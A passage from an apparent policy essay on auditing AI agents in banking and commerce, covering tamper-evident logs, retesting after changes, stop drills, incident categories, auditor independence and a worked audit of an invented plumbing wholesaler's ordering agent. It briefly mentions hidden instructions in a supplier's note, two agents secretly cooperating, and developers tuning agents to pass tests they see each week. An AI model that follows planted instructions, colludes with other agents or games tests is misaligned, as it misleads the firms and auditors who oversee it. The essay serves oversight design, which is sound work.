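| 1 | Ordinary logs that the supplier controls | The firm or the supplier |
| 2 | Signed entries, with a digital fingerprint of the log held by an outside witness | The supplier, but only before it signs the entry |
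| 3 | Entries that secure hardware ties to the software that made them | Someone who breaks the hardware's security |

Grade 2 would be enough to catch an employee who deletes a wrong refund from the log. Most firms probably don't need grade 3 for £12 refunds.

A record that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have saved only part of those pages. They recommend noting on every important record whether it is complete, which cases it covers and what it leaves out. If a bank's log omitted tool calls that had no confirmation, it would be missing the call that caused the double refund.

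Storing logs is cheap compared with staff time, but the logs contain customers' financial details. The bank therefore has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

### Changes that require new tests

AIUC lists ten groups of changes that should lead a firm to reassess an agent. They cover the model, its instructions, its data, its tools, its permissions, its memory and autonomy, the monitoring around it, its suppliers, its customers and scale, and new threats or incidents. Better Markets (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, adds behaviour outside the agent's documented scope, which is valuable because it applies even when nobody at the firm has changed anything. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding include the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

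Something on such a long list may change every week. If each change required 250 hours of new test preparation, a firm with weekly changes would spend 13,000 hours a year preparing tests. AIUC therefore recommends retesting only the affected parts if the firm can show that the rest is unaffected.

This works well for ordinary software but badly for a model's instructions. A new limit in the payment tool doesn't alter how the agent reads a message, but a new sentence in the instructions about joint accounts could change how it treats other accounts. A bank can deal with this by rerunning its existing tests automatically after every change, since its staff have already worked out the right results. It would then need a new audit only when the agent gained authority or the tests found a problem. The assessor should keep some tests private, because developers who see the same cases every week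 will adjust the agent to pass them.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

AIUC wants staff to be able to pause an agent, restrict it or withdraw its permissions, and wants firms to test that these steps work. RGP would add a reliable way to roll back an agent that behaves unexpectedly. AIUC also suggests measuring how long a firm takes to detect, contain and reverse a wrong action. The first of these can matter most:

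loss = wrong payments per hour × hours until the agent stops × amount per payment

Suppose a bank's agent starts to pay every refund twice. It handles 200 refunds an hour, each of £12. Staff take three hours to notice and another ten minutes to stop it, so the bank overpays by about £7,600. Halving the time to stop the agent would save £200, while halving the time to notice would save £3,600. A drill that tests only how quickly staff can stop the agent therefore misses most of the potential saving.

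EthicAI recommends periodic "AI-off" drills, in which staff do the work themselves. The drills take staff time, and customers may wait longer, but they show whether people can still take over. GFMA objects that exit plans have to be realistic, because a bank may be unable to replace a supplier's system. That objection is fair when applied to changing suppliers, but much weaker when applied to handling refunds by hand for a day.

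Switching off an agent can't bring back money that a thief has already withdrawn, so payments the bank can't recover still need a delay or an approval before they go out.

### A common classification of incidents

AIUC defines an incident broadly enough to cover customer harm, financial loss and unauthorised actions. A near miss is an event that could reasonably have become an incident but didn't, for instance because a control worked or someone intervened in time. Firms would classify both by the source of the failure, what went wrong, the consequence, how long detection took, which control limited the loss and what the firm corrected.

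For the double refund, the source is a tool that lost a confirmation, the failure is an erroneous action, and the consequence is a £12 loss. The correction is a payment system that blocks a second refund of the same fee. Another bank that used the same categories could find this case and check its own payment system.

GFMA, which opposes prescriptive rules, also wants clearer categories for AI incidents. It is mainly concerned that banks might have to report the same event twice under separate AI and cybersecurity rules, so it suggests building on an existing FSB incident format.

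Seranthaiya proposes an anonymous collection of reports, modelled on the confidential system that NASA runs for aviation. Getting firms to contribute would be difficult. American pilots have a reason to report their mistakes because doing so can protect them from some penalties. Supervisors could reasonably offer banks similar protection for near misses, but not for incidents in which customers lost money. They also shouldn't rank banks by the number of reports, because a bank that looks harder for near misses will find more.

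### Who should carry out the audit?

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence has three parts: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares components with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. They grade each from 0 to 3, and the whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades. So even a regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it used the same model and set-up as the agent, because both might misread the same sentence.

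Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve this. If n reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth only about two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test of nine AI judges from seven model families that together were worth roughly two independent ones, so using different suppliers helps less than one might expect. For the most important checks, they recommend adding fixed programs that don't learn, such as one that compares each invoice with its order.

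They illustrate this with an agent that checks a company's invoices and orders. The audit has to find four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an employee who rewrites the log, and two agents that secretly cooperate. The table gives the calculated chance that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed, for whichever kind the audit handles worst:

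| Who audits | AI used for checking | Records | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Same model family as the agent | Ordinary logs | 0% |
| External firm | Same model family | Signed and witnessed | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Different models and fixed programs | Tied to secure hardware | 51.6% |
| External firm | Different models and fixed programs | Tied to secure hardware | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | Different models and fixed programs | Ordinary logs | 0% |

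These figures follow from assumptions that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has measured them in real audits. Under a less favourable assumption about different models, 77.3% falls to 45.8% and 51.6% to 30.6%. The calculation also leaves out anything human auditors find themselves. Even so, it is a good reason to ask an outside auditor which model it uses and who controls the logs, as well as who pays its fee.

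How auditors are paid still matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly chosen auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fee, but a standard for AI agents could adopt all of these changes.

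Brundage and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the firms they audit. They also want auditors to have secure access to confidential information, because public documents rarely contain enough detail.

Competent assessors may be harder to find than independent ones. EthicAI reports that few people can choose the right tests for a particular system and judge whether the evidence is sufficient, though it benefits from that scarcity. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers some help by providing interview questions, a scale for rating a firm's practices and a report template based on accounting. The paper reports tests on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, so it does not show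 that the method works for agents.

If a standard demanded outside audits for every agent, firms would probably get superficial ones from the few assessors available. It would be better to require audits first for agents that can move large sums or take irreversible actions. AIUC, which would like to be one of the assessors, warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create false confidence.

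### An audit of an ordering agent

Suppose a plumbing wholesaler has an agent that turns tradespeople's emails into 20,000 orders a month. The wholesaler's insurer chooses the assessor and pays half the fee. The company and figures are invented, but the audit uses the elements above.

**Scope.** The agent may sell catalogue goods to existing customers at list prices, in orders of up to £5,000, and send them to addresses on file. It can't change prices, credit limits or addresses. The assessor also includes in the audit a separate program that buys stock from manufacturers, because the agent's orders can trigger it.

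**Evidence.** The assessor checks that the approved model, instructions, tools and permissions match those in use. She gets direct access to the records and picks her own samples. Her first finding, before she runs any tests, is that the order system contains 20,000 orders for October but the agent's log contains only 19,700. The other 300 are missing because they followed tool calls that timed out, and the log doesn't record those calls.

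**Tests.** The wholesaler wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of orders are wrong. To meet that standard, the agent can get at most eight orders wrong in 3,000 tests. The assessor draws old emails at random, and experienced staff work out the right order for each. If an email is unclear, the right response is to ask the customer.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 old emails | At most 8 wrong orders | 14 wrong, of which 9 confused boxes with single items |
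| Requests sent straight to the ordering tool | No way past the £5,000 limit | The tool accepted three £4,900 orders from one customer within a minute |
| An order for 400 valves instead of 40 | Staff can cancel before it causes a purchase that nobody can reverse | The stock program immediately bought 400 valves that the manufacturer won't take back |
| A pause during working hours | Agent stops within 5 minutes, with every open order accounted for | It stopped in 4 minutes, but staff overlooked two unconfirmed orders |

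**Findings.** The agent fails all four tests. Fourteen mistakes in 3,000 is a rate of 0.47%, just under the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 0.73%. The valve order is a cascade, because cancelling the customer's order the next morning wouldn't cancel the purchase from the manufacturer.

The wholesaler changes the ordering tool so that it always shows customers the number of single items and asks them to confirm. The agent then makes four mistakes on 3,000 new emails, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.3% and it passes the test. That could still mean 60 wrong orders a month, so customers need an easy way to return goods.

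**Conditions.** The assessor concludes that the agent is fit to handle orders of up to £1,000. Before raising this limit, the wholesaler must add a daily limit for each customer and make the stock program wait for staff to approve unusual purchases. It must also log calls that time out and repeat the pause drill within a month. The operations director, who is responsible for the agent, accepts the remaining risk and signs the decision.

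An adequate standard would specify which changes require a new audit. If the supplier updates the model, the wholesaler reruns the email tests but doesn't need to retest the limits in the ordering tool. If the sales department later wants the agent to offer discounts of up to 10%, a new audit is needed because the agent gains authority over prices and customers now have a reason to lie to it. A plumber might claim, for example, that another wholesaler quoted him less. The old emails can't be used to test how the agent would respond, so the assessor needs simulated customers who haggle and make false claims.

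The audit may pay for itself. If each wrong order costs £40 to correct, cutting errors from 14 to 4 in every 3,000 orders saves about £32,000 a year for a wholesaler with 20,000 orders a month. A wholesaler with 500 orders a month would save only about £800, so it would do better to run fewer tests and have someone check every large order.

### Binding rules or flexible principles?

Better Markets argues that a voluntary menu of practices "risks becoming a document that validates whatever an institution was already doing". It wants national authorities to turn the FSB's practices into "supervisory expectations with teeth". It also proposes a presumption against full autonomy for agents that act on customers' funds, and would require the bank to justify any exception.

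GFMA replies that "rigid, technology-specific expectations would quickly become obsolete". GFIA worries that overly detailed guidance, even if voluntary, could lead to "de facto prescriptive expectations", since a supervisor might treat an example from a large bank as the minimum for a small insurer. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA, 2026) agrees that "flexibility is essential", but it helped write GFIA's response and repeats much of it, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

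Not all independent assessors want binding rules. EthicAI supports flexible principles, but objects that several of the FSB's practices "state the right standard without supplying the means to verify it". It suggests that every firm follow every practice, with more in-depth evidence for riskier agents. A low-risk agent might need only an entry in a register, while a high-risk one would need an independent review before release.

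GFMA's objection is a weak argument against the kind of rule suggested earlier, which would let a bank choose its tests but require it to record its pass mark, the number of tests and the results. The rule could also require retesting after a material change, since GFMA itself writes that approval before release is not enough for systems whose abilities can change afterwards.

The two sides also disagree less about high-risk agents than their language suggests. GFIA describes an insurer that treated a customer-support system as higher-risk because it faced customers, and approved the system only after addressing the risks it had identified. GFIA doesn't report how many tests the insurer ran or what result would have stopped the release. The rule described above would require the insurer to record both.

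The rule could stay short, with the details in an annex. Better Markets wants a review at least every 18 to 24 months, while GFIA fears that frequent revisions will create uncertainty. RGP's proposal to separate lasting principles from technical guidance would satisfy both, because experts could update the list of attacks to test against without changing a bank's basic duties.

### Lessons from card security and financial audit

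Since 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies have enforced a common security standard, mainly through contracts, for businesses that handle card numbers. If a shop breaks the rules, the card company can fine the bank that processes the shop's payments, and the bank can pass on the cost. The shop can eventually lose the ability to take cards. The largest shops need a full assessment every year, while many small ones fill in a questionnaire.

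Passing an assessment did not keep a company secure. The payment processor Heartland passed in April 2008, the same year that thieves captured data from about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves started copying 40 million card numbers from its tills. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If investigators always find a lapse afterwards, nobody can tell whether the standard itself was too weak. A published count of later losses, like the one suggested for AIUC, should therefore show how many of the agents involved had followed every rule.

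Financial audit relies on law. Listed companies in the United States have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, auditors need a licence, and investors can sue them. These rules didn't prevent Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work.

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required independent directors to choose the auditor, although the company still pays. The inspections have not made every audit good, but they let the public see how often inspectors find problems. In 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they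 reviewed, though they deliberately choose some of the riskier ones.

Auditors of AI agents have no equivalent inspector. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an "auditor of auditors" for AI developers that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could reasonably oversee audits of deployers' agents too. It should also examine the AI tools that auditors use, because Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Britain's audit regulator found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affect audit quality.

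A wholesaler has no financial supervisor, so the card companies' method would suit it better. A large contractor could refuse to order through a wholesaler's agent without a current audit, and an insurer could make an audit a condition of cover. Banks could give outside agents access to payments only if their suppliers had passed an audit. But a bank could then set the standard too high for any agent that moves customers' savings to better accounts. Consumer groups and the suppliers of outside agents should therefore help to write the standard, and a supplier should be able to appeal to someone other than the bank.
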